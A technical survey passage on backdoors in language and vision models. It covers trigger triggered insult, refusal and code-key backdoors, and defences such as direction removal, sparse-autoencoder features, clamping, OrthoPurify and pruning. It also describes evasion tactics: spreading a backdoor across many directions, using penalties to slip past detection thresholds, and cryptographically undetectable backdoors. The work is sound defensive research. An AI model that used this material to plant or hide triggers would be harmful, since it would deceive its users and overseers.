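| Refusal, year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Code, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 84.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| Code, year | 0.0 | 91.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 33.0 |

NEEDLE has the lowest mean ASR because overwriting failed on the code attacks. That comparison is not quite fair to overwriting, because the code backdoor acts only on coding requests and overwriting trained on general instructions, while NEEDLE estimated its direction for those attacks from coding prompts. Judged by ASR alone, overwriting matched or beat NEEDLE in seven of the eight insult and refusal cases.

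However, overwriting changed the models far more. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much each repair altered next-token probabilities on prompts without the trigger. NEEDLE averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for overwriting. Overwriting the refusal backdoors also raised the rate of harmful responses from at most 7% to between 19% and 23%. A direction seems to be a more precise target than the whole set of weights if the defender knows the trigger and estimates the direction well.

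The evaluation measures whether the attacker's text appears in responses to triggered prompts. It does not measure how well those responses answer the prompts, so it has no equivalent of recovered accuracy.

### Getting the direction right

The ASR depended heavily on which tokens were used to estimate the direction. When the researchers estimated the Gemma insult direction from the last token of the prompt and deleted it without protecting refusals, the ASR stayed at 100%. Using the first token of the response lowered it to 78.5%, and averaging over the whole response lowered it to 5.5%. On Qwen, the same three choices left ASRs of 9.0%, 26.5% and 2.5%. A defender who tried only the last prompt token on Gemma could have wrongly concluded that no single direction carried the backdoor.

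An average over the response may also capture more than the trigger. In the insult attack, the triggered responses contain an insult and the ordinary ones don't, so the difference in activations partly reflects the difference in text. When the researchers identified the words that each direction makes more likely, the insult direction on Gemma gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE" as well as pieces of the trigger, "Bad" and "MAGIC". The directions NEEDLE deletes in these cases therefore mix recognition of the trigger with preparation of the attacker's output. For the refusal attack, the researchers avoided most of this problem by pairing the triggered and untriggered prompts with the same response.

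Extending the edit to the early layers of the Gemma insult model removed the remaining 3% attack success rate, but it increased the loss of general ability from 0.21% to 4.05% and made the change in next-token probabilities about four times as large.

Most of the backdoored models in the study were trained with adapters, which restrict how the weights can change and might make a one-direction backdoor more likely. The appendix therefore includes two models that the researchers backdoored by training all the weights. NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.0% on Gemma and to 2.0% on Qwen, with little loss of ability. Harmful responses rose by 1.34 points on Gemma and 2.54 points on Qwen. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with an adapter, NEEDLE lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.5%.

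These extra tests cover only the insult triggered by "BadMagic", a short fixed reply that may be unusually easy to remove. The researchers conclude that the backdoor remains concentrated along a single direction even after full training. But removing one direction at each of 23 layers was enough to stop it, and those directions can differ between layers.

### Suppressing neurons instead

BD-VAX is the method in this comparison closest to pruning. The defender trains six pairs of models, each with one clean model and one containing an invented backdoor, so the real trigger isn't needed. Differences between the paired models show which parts of the network tend to change when it learns a backdoor. The defender suppresses the 35% of MLP channels that look most suspicious and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

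MLP channels have a privileged basis, so they are a more natural place to look for backdoor neurons than the residual stream. Even so, BD-VAX left the "BadMagic" refusal on Gemma at 96.5%, though it nearly eliminated the insult triggered by the year on both models.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from suppressing channels. On the year-triggered insult, ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples did as well as BD-VAX, with an ASR of 0% on both models. On the Gemma code attacks, clean fine-tuning left ASRs of 98.0% and 95.0%, compared with 29.5% and 12.5% for BD-VAX. Suppression probably helped there, though BD-VAX also used twice as many clean examples. BD-VAX suppressed 35% of the channels, whereas Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed only 1% to 3% of the neurons in ResNet-18. Suppressing that many channels does not isolate a small set of backdoor neurons, but it doesn't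 show that no such set exists either.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the response

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary, let researchers look for directions without choosing one contrast in advance. The rebuilt activation is

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, usually called a feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly it is present. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the autoencoder can separate features that overlap in superposition. However, the features it learns may not be the ones the network uses.

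Antoun and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers first looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but inactive on translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggers that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggers. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

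They then tested whether the features controlled the language. They removed features by rebuilding the activation with up to ten of the best detectors set to zero. They added a feature by adding its direction while the model continued a prompt without the trigger. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, from autoencoders trained on data with about 1% triggered text. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

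| Language and place | Best F1 | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in triggered switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

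All three places had perfect detectors, but only residual-stream features gave much control. In the best French case, removing features lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. Most of this drop came from one feature. Removing the most effective single feature in the same autoencoder lowered the French rate by 67 percentage points, and the equivalent for German was 90 points out of 92.

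Attention and MLP features gave weak results because the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 are only what that layer adds to the residual stream. By then, the stream already contains the trigger signal that earlier layers wrote, so deleting one layer's response to the trigger leaves that signal in place. These results do not rule out a causal role for attention or MLPs in general.

A second result separates detection from control more clearly. For each language, four autoencoders covered the residual stream at layer 15. Two of them contained a perfect detector, yet replacing the activation with their reconstruction reduced switching from near certainty to between 0% and 33% before the researchers removed any feature. The reconstruction kept enough information to tell that the trigger was present but lost much of what the model needed to act on it. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases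 from their removal results because the autoencoder had already damaged the backdoor.

One feature was also the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Since the feature is active for both, something else must determine which language the model uses, perhaps the feature's strength or another direction. A shared best detector appeared in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and in none of the 10 eligible layers of the 1-billion-parameter model.

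A feature can also result from the response instead of causing it. At the last layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts, and it mostly promoted common French words. Adding it never switched more than 3% of prompts to French, and removing the candidate features raised the rate of French responses from 71% to 77%. A method that needs less compute, which estimates each feature's influence from gradients, had ranked this feature among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts, so a defender who relied on that ranking would have edited the wrong feature.

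In the German results, a direction seems to be necessary for the backdoor but unable to produce the behaviour alone. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little German for one direction to switch it. However, an autoencoder trained without any triggered text found a residual-stream feature at layer 15 that switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. So a direction that induces German does exist, but the autoencoders trained on triggered text did not find it. The trigger may also produce German by another route, which the experiment could not check because that autoencoder's reconstruction stopped the German trigger from working.

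A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to use autoencoders of this last kind. At layer 26, removing the best features found with them lowered triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. However, the researchers still chose those features by comparing triggered with untriggered prompts.

### How the poisoning method changes the features

Zeng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why defences that work on some language-model backdoors fail on others. They compared dirty-label and clean-label poisoning of a classifier. A dirty-label attacker might add the trigger to sports stories and relabel them as business, while a clean-label attacker would add it to stories already about business and keep their labels.

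In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defences BEEAR and CROW reduced the average attack success rate for dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left the rate for clean-label attacks at around 90%. A third defence, RepGuard, worked better against clean-label attacks, with an average success rate of 30.6%, compared with 91.7% for dirty-label attacks.

To explain the difference, the researchers ran clean and triggered inputs through a clean model and a backdoored one. For each attack, they took the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the predicted label and sorted them by when they were active. Interaction features become active mainly when the backdoored model receives a triggered input, while suppressed features switch off. Weight-modified features are stronger in the backdoored model with or without the trigger, and the rest are mixed. The table gives the total counts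 across three triggers in Gemma-2-9B-IT, trained to classify news.

| Type of feature | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 15 | 35 |

The pattern makes sense because dirty labels contradict the text, so the model has to learn that the trigger overrides it. With clean labels, the trigger is one more sign of a class that the text already indicates, and the model can attach it to features it already uses for that class. Removing those features would also remove some of the model's ordinary ability.

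The "mixed" category is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it contains every feature that fails the other three tests. One such feature had an average activation of 26 to 29 in the three ordinary conditions and 52.9 when the backdoored model saw the trigger. It did not count as an interaction feature because its activation had to more than double. The counts also do not measure the dimension of the trigger shift, since an autoencoder can split one direction among several similar features.

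Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair the models by clamping, which sets suspicious features to the values they take in a clean reference model. They chose the features whose activations differed most from those on a small clean sample, without using the trigger or the attacker's label. Unlike setting features to zero, clamping can restore a feature that the trigger switches off. The ASR was at most 15.4% in all 54 combinations of model, dataset and attack when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and at most 28.2% when it was the original pretrained model. Both figures are best cases, because the researchers report the lowest ASR they reached while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level.

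The clamping results support the view that the features matter to the backdoor. They fit less well with the paper's claim that the failure of existing defences is "structural rather than methodological", because the same procedure worked on both kinds of attack. The type of poisoning does not fully explain the failure either. The attacks in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* all train the model to give a false response after the trigger, as dirty-label attacks do, yet CROW reduced their average ASR to 5.0% on Gemma and only to 63.3% on Qwen.

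### Two accounts of a language switch

Two other studies of the Gaperon models seem at first to disagree about whether a backdoor uses the network's ordinary mechanisms. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the triggers rely on attention heads that also handle language in normal text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* describes a signal that avoids the model's usual representation of French for much of its path.

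Both use activation patching. The researchers run the model once with the real trigger and once with a corrupted version, then copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves back towards French, that component carries some of the trigger's effect.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and ranked the attention heads by their effect. They made a second ranking without triggers by comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two rankings had three to six of their top ten heads in common. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

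A backdoor may share a head without depending on it. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became clearly worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in German passages. For French, disabling them had no significant effect in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. Other components may also be able to perform the same function, in which case disabling a few heads would leave the backdoor working, just as pruning one of two duplicate neurons would.

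In the latent-detour study, the attention heads that combine the French trigger's nine tokens are in layers 3 to 7 of the 8-billion-parameter model. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%, so there is no small group of heads to prune at this step. The order of the trigger's three words hardly matters. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time when the words were completely reversed.

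Language probes miss the signal between about layers 17 and 26. Corrupting the last trigger position at any layer still stops the switch, and the last MLP accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

These findings are mostly compatible, since an attention head can read and write many directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger and ordinary French overlap most clearly at one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30. These heads come after the layers where the probes fail, so the trigger's signal could travel separately from that of ordinary French through the middle layers and join the normal route to French near the end. The latent-detour study reports that its last-layer findings confirm those of Lasnier and colleagues.

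The studies agree less on which late components matter. Apart from the last MLP, the latent-detour study found a sizeable contribution only from the attention in layer 17, not from layers 27 and 30. Their different methods could explain this. One study corrupted the trigger with random noise and measured the model's general preference for French words, while the other used fake triggers and measured the probability of one particular next word.

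The evidence that the hidden signal is perpendicular to the ordinary French direction is also weaker than the description suggests. The researchers tried to measure the angle directly, but between layers 16 and 29 the French direction varied too much between sentence pairs to provide a stable comparison. They showed only that probes trained on 30 pairs of ordinary sentences miss the signal.

These probes failed because they were designed to detect French, which the model was not yet representing. The trigger itself was detectable at layer 15 of the same model, where autoencoder features chosen for their response to it identified it almost perfectly. A probe based on the attacker's expected output can work only at layers where the model represents that output in its usual way, which for this trigger excludes much of the network. Anthropic's probes were instead designed to detect a general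 sense of danger, which happened to be present when its sleeper agents misbehaved.

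## Backdoors that occupy many directions

In most of the vision transformers and language models discussed so far, removing one direction, or one per layer, stopped the backdoor. A backdoor could resist this removal if its trigger shifted the activations differently for each input. The average shift would then explain little of any individual shift, and the attack success rate (ASR) would fall only after a defender removed many directions.

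Suppose that every trigger shift in a 512-neuron layer has length 10. Its component along one shared direction is always 3, and the rest varies from input to input, spread evenly over 91 other directions. Of the average squared length of 100, the shared direction accounts for 9 and each of the others for 1. If the varying parts average to zero, the average shift has length 3, and removing its direction leaves 91% of the squared length. The dimension of the trigger shift is $100^2/(9^2 + 91\times 1^2)$, or about 58.

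A backdoor can't stay this spread out up to the output. In the last layer of a two-class classifier, let $w$ be the unit vector along which the network compares the two labels. If the correct label leads by at least 5 on every clean image, a trigger that always works must give $w\cdot\delta_n > 5$ for every shift $\delta_n$, so the average shift must be longer than 5. With ten classes, the label depends on at most nine directions in the last layer. Removing all nine stops any backdoor but also stops the network from classifying. A backdoor that needs dozens of directions is therefore possible only in earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers that follow can turn many shifts into the same label.

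### Testing how many directions a backdoor needs

A defender who knows the trigger can measure this with a top-$k$ projection test:

1. Collect pairs of inputs with and without the trigger, using inputs on which the attack works. Set half of the pairs aside.
2. Choose a layer and compute the trigger shift for each of the $N$ remaining pairs. Stack the shifts as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$, without subtracting their mean.
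3. Compute the singular value decomposition $\Delta = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the squared shift lies along each. The squared singular values divided by $N$ are the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ used to calculate the dimension.
4. For $k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, run the network on the held-out inputs, replacing each activation $h$ at that layer with $h - V_kV_k^\top h$, where $V_k$ contains the first $k$ columns of $V$.
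5. Plot ASR, recovered accuracy and clean accuracy against $k$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with $k$ random directions, using several random draws.

The held-out inputs matter because 200 shifts span at most 200 directions, so removing those directions erases the shifts completely, even if they are pure noise. Removing $k$ random directions shows how much damage comes from removing any $k$ directions. The table compares a trigger that shifts every input along one direction with the spread-out trigger from the example.

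| Directions removed | One-direction trigger, squared shift left | Spread-out trigger, squared shift left | Spread-out trigger after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0% | 82% | 98% |
| 42 | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| 92 | 0% | 0% | 82% |

Comparing against random directions from the whole activation space is a lenient test, because most of them barely affect the network. A stricter test draws the random directions from those along which clean activations vary most.

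The attack success rate (ASR) may hardly move as the shift shrinks and then fall suddenly, because the predicted label changes only when the attacker's label loses its lead over the others. Plotting that lead, or the probability of the attacker's output, shows the gradual change. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of backdoored models that answer questions about images, reports a large change that ASR does not measure. In one model, poisoning raised the average per-token probability of the attacker's refusal on clean images from 13% to 51%, although the model still answered questions about those images normally.

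ASR can fall slowly even when the backdoor needs only a few directions. The singular vectors are ordered by how far the trigger moves the activations along each one, which may differ from how much later layers use each direction. A bright patch could cause 11 large, harmless changes and one small change that selects the attacker's label. ASR would then stay high until $k = 12$, even though removing the twelfth direction alone would disable the backdoor. Later layers may also rebuild the signal, so the test should cover several layers.

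### Triggers that differ between images

The most obvious way to vary the shifts is to use a different trigger for each input. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), the attacker trains one network to hide a short string in an image as faint noise and another to read the string back. The noise depends on the image, so no two poisoned images share a pattern. In ResNet-18 networks, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images from 200 ImageNet classes and on 100% of photographs of 100 celebrities.

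The backdoor also resisted Fine-Pruning. With 20% of the last convolutional layer's neurons removed, its ASR stayed above 95% on both datasets, while the ASR of two attacks with fixed triggers dropped sharply. Li and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few independent neurons for a simple fixed trigger, and that a varying trigger is more complicated. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how many neurons or directions the backdoor used. The backdoor may instead have survived because it used neurons that are also active on clean images, which Fine-Pruning removes last.

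Triggers with different pixels can still produce the same shift inside the network. All of these triggers hide the same string, so the network could learn to detect the string and represent its presence along one direction. The attack worked on nearly 100% of images from an unrelated photo collection and on images of random noise, which is consistent with a general detector. When the researchers added noise made for one image to a different image, the attack still succeeded on 98.1% of the celebrity photographs but on only 23.3% of the ImageNet images, so the match between noise and image mattered mainly for the ImageNet network.

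The evidence from activations is also mixed. The spectral-signature method, which looks for poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variation, gave unexpectedly large scores to clean images. The trigger shifts may have pointed in too many directions to stand out, or they may have been small relative to ordinary differences between images. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, however, includes the same attack under the name SSBA, and editing the weights against a single direction brought its ASR below 5%. At least in those networks, the trigger's effect on the output depended on one direction, even though its pixels varied.

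### Position-dependent features and multiple triggers

A fixed trigger might also need many directions if the network detects different parts of it with different features. Steering results from the vision transformer study suggest this, but the study did not count the directions.

The dimension of the trigger shift would depend on how the defender treats positions. Suppose a faint picture covers all 196 patches of an image and shifts each patch's activation along its own direction, by the same amount in every image. The dimension is 1 if the defender joins the activations of all the patches into one long vector, but it could be as high as 196 if the defender pools the patches as separate 768-number vectors. If it is 196, a projection that is the same for every patch would have to remove about a quarter of the space at each position, while one that can differ between positions would remove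 only one direction at each.

Several triggers for the same target could also add directions. Suppose three triggers produce perpendicular shifts of length 10. Each shift has dimension 1, but together they span three dimensions, so removing the direction of their average leaves two-thirds of the squared length of each. The network could instead merge the three signals early on, since they all lead to the same output. A defender could tell these cases apart by removing the direction estimated from one trigger and measuring the ASR of the other two.

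*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports a test of the reverse case, in which one trigger has three possible target outputs. The trigger produced one of these outputs on 99.8% of images before the repair and on none afterwards. This shows that a projection method can work even when the output is more varied, but it provides little evidence about how a network combines several triggers.

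### The rank of a weight change

Much of the recent evidence for compact backdoors comes from changes in the weights, which need not have the same number of dimensions as the trigger shift. Suppose that fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, and that the trigger changes the layer's input from $z$ to $z'$. Before any nonlinearity, the trigger shift in the layer's output is

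$$(W+\Delta W)(z'-z) = W(z'-z) + \Delta W(z'-z).$$

If $\Delta W$ has rank $r$, the second term lies in a space of at most $r$ dimensions. This limit does not apply to the first term, which includes the trigger's ordinary effects, such as the edges and colours that a clean network would also detect in a coloured patch. Later nonlinear layers can spread the shift over more dimensions.

The rank of $\Delta W$ can also be much larger than the number of directions the shift spans. If the trigger always changes the layer's input by the same vector $q$, the output always shifts by $(W+\Delta W)q$, so the shift spans only one direction even if $\Delta W$ has full rank.

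Low-rank adapters keep the rank of $\Delta W$ small no matter how complicated the trigger is, so a backdoor planted this way may look compact because of how the attacker inserted it. This caveat applies to most of the models in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, but not to the two backdoored without adapters.

Weight directions also come in two kinds. The singular value decomposition writes the update as

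$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Component $i$ responds to input along $v_i$ and produces output along $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. Weight orthogonalisation removes a direction from a matrix's output, whereas a repair that targets $v_i$ removes the update's response to input along $v_i$. Neither repair directly measures how many dimensions the trigger shift spans.

### Removing one component of an update

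*ProjLens* examines LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images. The model's projector, a two-layer network, converts image features into vectors that the language model can use. The researchers planted four backdoors by training all the projector's weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger in an image made the model refuse to answer, add an unwanted sentence to a caption, describe a pink elephant that was not there, or comply with harmful requests.

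The updates had no dominant component. In the projector's second matrix, the largest component accounted for less than 50% of the variance for the harmful-request backdoor and about 20% for the others. The researchers then subtracted the largest one or two components from one matrix at a time. The table shows the model's task performance on what appear to be triggered inputs, which is closer to recovered accuracy than to ASR.

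| Backdoor and score | Before | First matrix, one removed | First matrix, two removed | Second matrix, one removed | Second matrix, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, correct answers | 6.0% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Added sentence, caption score | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| False caption, caption score | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Harmful requests, harmless replies | 29–30% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 37.9% | 52.2% |

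Removing one component from the right matrix reversed most of the damage from the refusal and harmful-request backdoors. The refusal model recovered to 65.6% accuracy, close to the 66.7% it scored on clean images. The caption results are much weaker: the two captioning models scored 0.92 and 0.95 on clean images, more than twice the best score after any of these removals. Subtracting part of the update can also undo ordinary training, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the backdoor survived.

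Rebuilding the refusal backdoor took more components than disabling it. Adding only the largest component of each update to the clean projector gave an attack success rate of 0%, while adding the three largest gave 75.4%. A component can therefore be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient to produce it.

The researchers also conclude that the projector has no dedicated trigger neurons, because its neurons' average activations and firing frequencies had almost the same distributions on clean and triggered images. But these distributions do not show how individual neurons changed. They could stay the same if one neuron's activation rose and another's fell by the same amount, and a few trigger neurons among thousands would barely change them.

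Another result seems to point to a single activation direction. The researchers compared each image's projector output before and after poisoning, and found that the main direction of change was nearly the same for clean and triggered images. The similarity was between 92% and 99.8%, depending on the backdoor. But this change comes from training the projector. If $f_c$ is the clean projector, $f_p$ the poisoned one and $e(x) = f_p(x) - f_c(x)$, then the trigger shift is

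$$f_p(x') - f_p(x) = [f_c(x') - f_c(x)] + [e(x') - e(x)].$$

Even if $e(x)$ and $e(x')$ are almost parallel, their difference may point in another direction. For example, (100, 2) and (101, −2) have a cosine similarity of more than 0.999, but their difference is (1, −4), which lies mostly along the second axis. The study's finding is compatible with a trigger shift that spans either one direction or many.

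### Comparing poisoned and benign updates

OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looks for directions in the poisoned update that ordinary training would not use. It does not assume that the largest components contain the backdoor. The defender needs the original pretrained weights and a small clean dataset, but not the trigger.

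The defender first trains a copy of the pretrained model for a few steps on clean data, then takes the ten strongest input directions from its update and from the suspicious one. Call these two sets of directions $V_{pb}$ and $V_{bd}$. The principal angles between the spaces they span come from

$$V_{bd}^\top V_{pb} = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top.$$

An angle near zero means that both updates use that direction, and an angle near 90 degrees means that the clean update hardly uses it. By default, the defender selects every direction of the suspicious update with an angle above 50 degrees. If $D$ contains these directions, the repaired matrix is

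$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{bd} - \Delta W_{bd}DD^\top.$$

The researchers compared the top five directions of poisoned updates with those of a fully trained benign model. Most angles were below 30 degrees, but one exceeded 70 degrees for each of six attacks. In the main tests, the repair used 64 clean examples and cut the attack success rate to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and the six attacks. It also cut the success rate of two attacks from 100% to 0% when the attacker trained all 7.06 billion parameters of LLaVA, so the result does not depend on low-rank adapters.

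The researchers checked whether the choice of directions mattered by removing the same number of directions, selected either at random from the top ten or for being most closely aligned with the benign update. The table shows the results on LLaVA image captions.

| Attack | Directions removed | ASR, OrthoPurify | Average ASR, random | ASR, most benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 | 0% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
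| Blended | 5 | 0% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| WaNet | 4 | 0% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA, different for each image | 6 | 0% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 0% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| VLOOD | 7 | 0% | 42.7% | 4.5% |

The results for BadNets, Blended and TrojVLM are good evidence that the selected directions matter. The comparison is less informative for ISSBA and VLOOD because, if the counts refer to one matrix, the six or seven most benign directions out of ten must include some that OrthoPurify selected. This overlap can't explain the WaNet result, because four selected and four benign directions out of ten can all be different. The researchers suggest that the backdoor also relies on ordinary task directions. Consistent with this, keeping only the selected directions of the update gave a low ASR.

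Six of the ten strongest directions is not especially compact, even if it is a small share of a large matrix. The number also depends on how many directions the defender examines. When the defender examined only the top three, several attacks kept a high attack success rate. The method also selected directions in models trained without poisoned data, so a direction with a large angle does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

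An attacker can deliberately make a backdoor use more weight directions. In a test of OrthoPurify, penalising the largest singular values during poisoning raised the number of selected directions from 7 to as many as 17, apparently counted across both matrices. The attack success rate before repair stayed above 99%. OrthoPurify still reduced it to 0% for most penalty strengths, and to 7.6% in the worst case, because it removes as many directions as it finds, whereas a method limited to one direction might have failed.

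A different penalty pushed the backdoor towards directions that clean training also uses. At several penalty strengths, more than 90% of attacks survived the default 50-degree threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees cut the attack success rate to 0%, but a defender who did not suspect this tactic would have had little reason to do so.

### Proofs that undetectable backdoors can exist

Cryptography gives a more general reason to doubt that any search will find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors can exist, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly.

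The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" adds a digital-signature check to a classifier. An input activates the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, and producing one requires the attacker's secret key. If nobody can forge a signature, a defender who can only query the network cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. A defender who can inspect the weights may notice the signature check.

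The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the output weights are trained. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from a distribution with a secret structure, then trains the output weights in the normal way. Distinguishing these first-layer weights from ordinary random ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard because an efficient solution would also solve difficult problems about lattices.

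Each first-layer neuron computes a cosine, and adding the secret pattern to an input shifts the cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the neuron's sign, so an activation $h$ becomes roughly $-h$, a shift of about $-2h$. The secret pattern is a single direction in input space, but the shifts it causes across inputs span as many dimensions as the activations themselves. Projecting out all those directions would remove all the information the activations carry about the input.

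These proofs are about networks that an attacker could build, rather than networks that people have actually poisoned. The attacker must control the network's design or its supposedly random weights, so contributing training examples is not enough. The proofs also concern only detecting a backdoor, not removing it. In the second construction, a defender can remove the backdoor without knowing whether there is one, by drawing a new random first layer and retraining the output weights on the same data.

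## Why pruning and projection disagree about the same network

Pruning and projection can start from the same measurements. A defender who knows the trigger runs each image through the network with and without the trigger, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. Trigger-activated change (TAC) summarises these shifts one neuron at a time, while the backdoor direction summarises them as a single vector. The two methods can disagree because each summary omits some information, or because the defenders knew different things about the attack, edited different layers, or tested their repairs differently.

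### What TAC keeps and what it loses

Let $\delta_{n,i}$ be the change that the trigger causes in neuron $i$ on input $n$. If each neuron outputs one number, the TAC that Zheng and colleagues defined is the average size of this change, $m_i$. The version that Iwahana and colleagues use keeps the sign and gives $s_i$:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|\delta_{n,i}|, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_{n,i}.$$

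The signed values $s_i$ form a vector, the average trigger shift, and scaling it to unit length gives the backdoor direction. They satisfy $|s_i| \le m_i$, with equality only if the trigger never raises neuron $i$ on some inputs and lowers it on others. If this holds for every neuron, ranking neurons by TAC is the same as ranking them by the size of their weight in the backdoor direction. Pruning the top $k$ neurons then removes the $k$ largest entries of the average trigger shift, whereas projection removes the whole vector.

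The rankings can differ when the trigger raises a neuron's activation on some inputs and lowers it on others. Suppose the trigger changes one neuron's activation by +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the rest, and always changes a second neuron's by +1. The TAC scores are 3 and 1, so a defender prunes the first neuron. The average shift is (0, 1), so projection removes the second neuron's activation and leaves the first unchanged.

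Which repair works depends on the next layer. If the first neuron is near zero on clean inputs, two ReLU neurons that read it with weights of 1 and −1 can detect a change in either direction and pass it on to the attacker's label. Pruning then stops the attack, but projecting out the average shift does not. If later layers read only the second neuron, only the projection stops the attack.

TAC also doesn't show which neurons move together. Suppose the trigger changes every neuron in a 512-neuron layer by exactly 3 on every input. In one network, each neuron always moves the same way, so a single direction describes every shift. In another, the sign is random for each neuron and each input, so describing the shifts takes all 512 directions. Every neuron has a TAC of 3 in both networks, so a defender could not tell from TAC scores whether removing one direction would work.

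The length of the average shift does distinguish these two networks. It is about 68 in the first and close to zero in the second. A useful summary compares it with the length of the individual shifts:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \bar\delta\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert\delta_n\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average shift. The ratio $\rho$ is 1 if every input shifts identically and 0 if the shifts cancel. Projecting out the average direction removes at least a share $\rho$ of the squared shift, so little of the shift can remain when $\rho$ is near 1. A low value is less conclusive, because shifts along a single line can point in opposite directions and cancel in the average.

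Convolutional layers add another difference because each neuron there is a map with one value per image position. The original TAC is the Euclidean length of the change over the whole map. If a trigger raises a neuron's value by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at another, the neuron's TAC is about 2.8, but its average over positions does not change. In networks such as ResNet-18, the classifier receives only these averages, so a neuron in the last convolutional layer can have a high TAC without affecting the predicted label.

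### Pruning methods disagree with each other

A disagreement between pruning and projection is hard to interpret without knowing how much pruning results vary on their own. Xu and colleagues applied four pruning defences to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for five of their attacks. Adap-Blend is a variant of the blended attack that keeps the correct labels on some triggered images, which makes triggered and clean activations harder to separate.

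| Attack | Before repair | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.99% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 58.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Input-Aware | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 1.6% |

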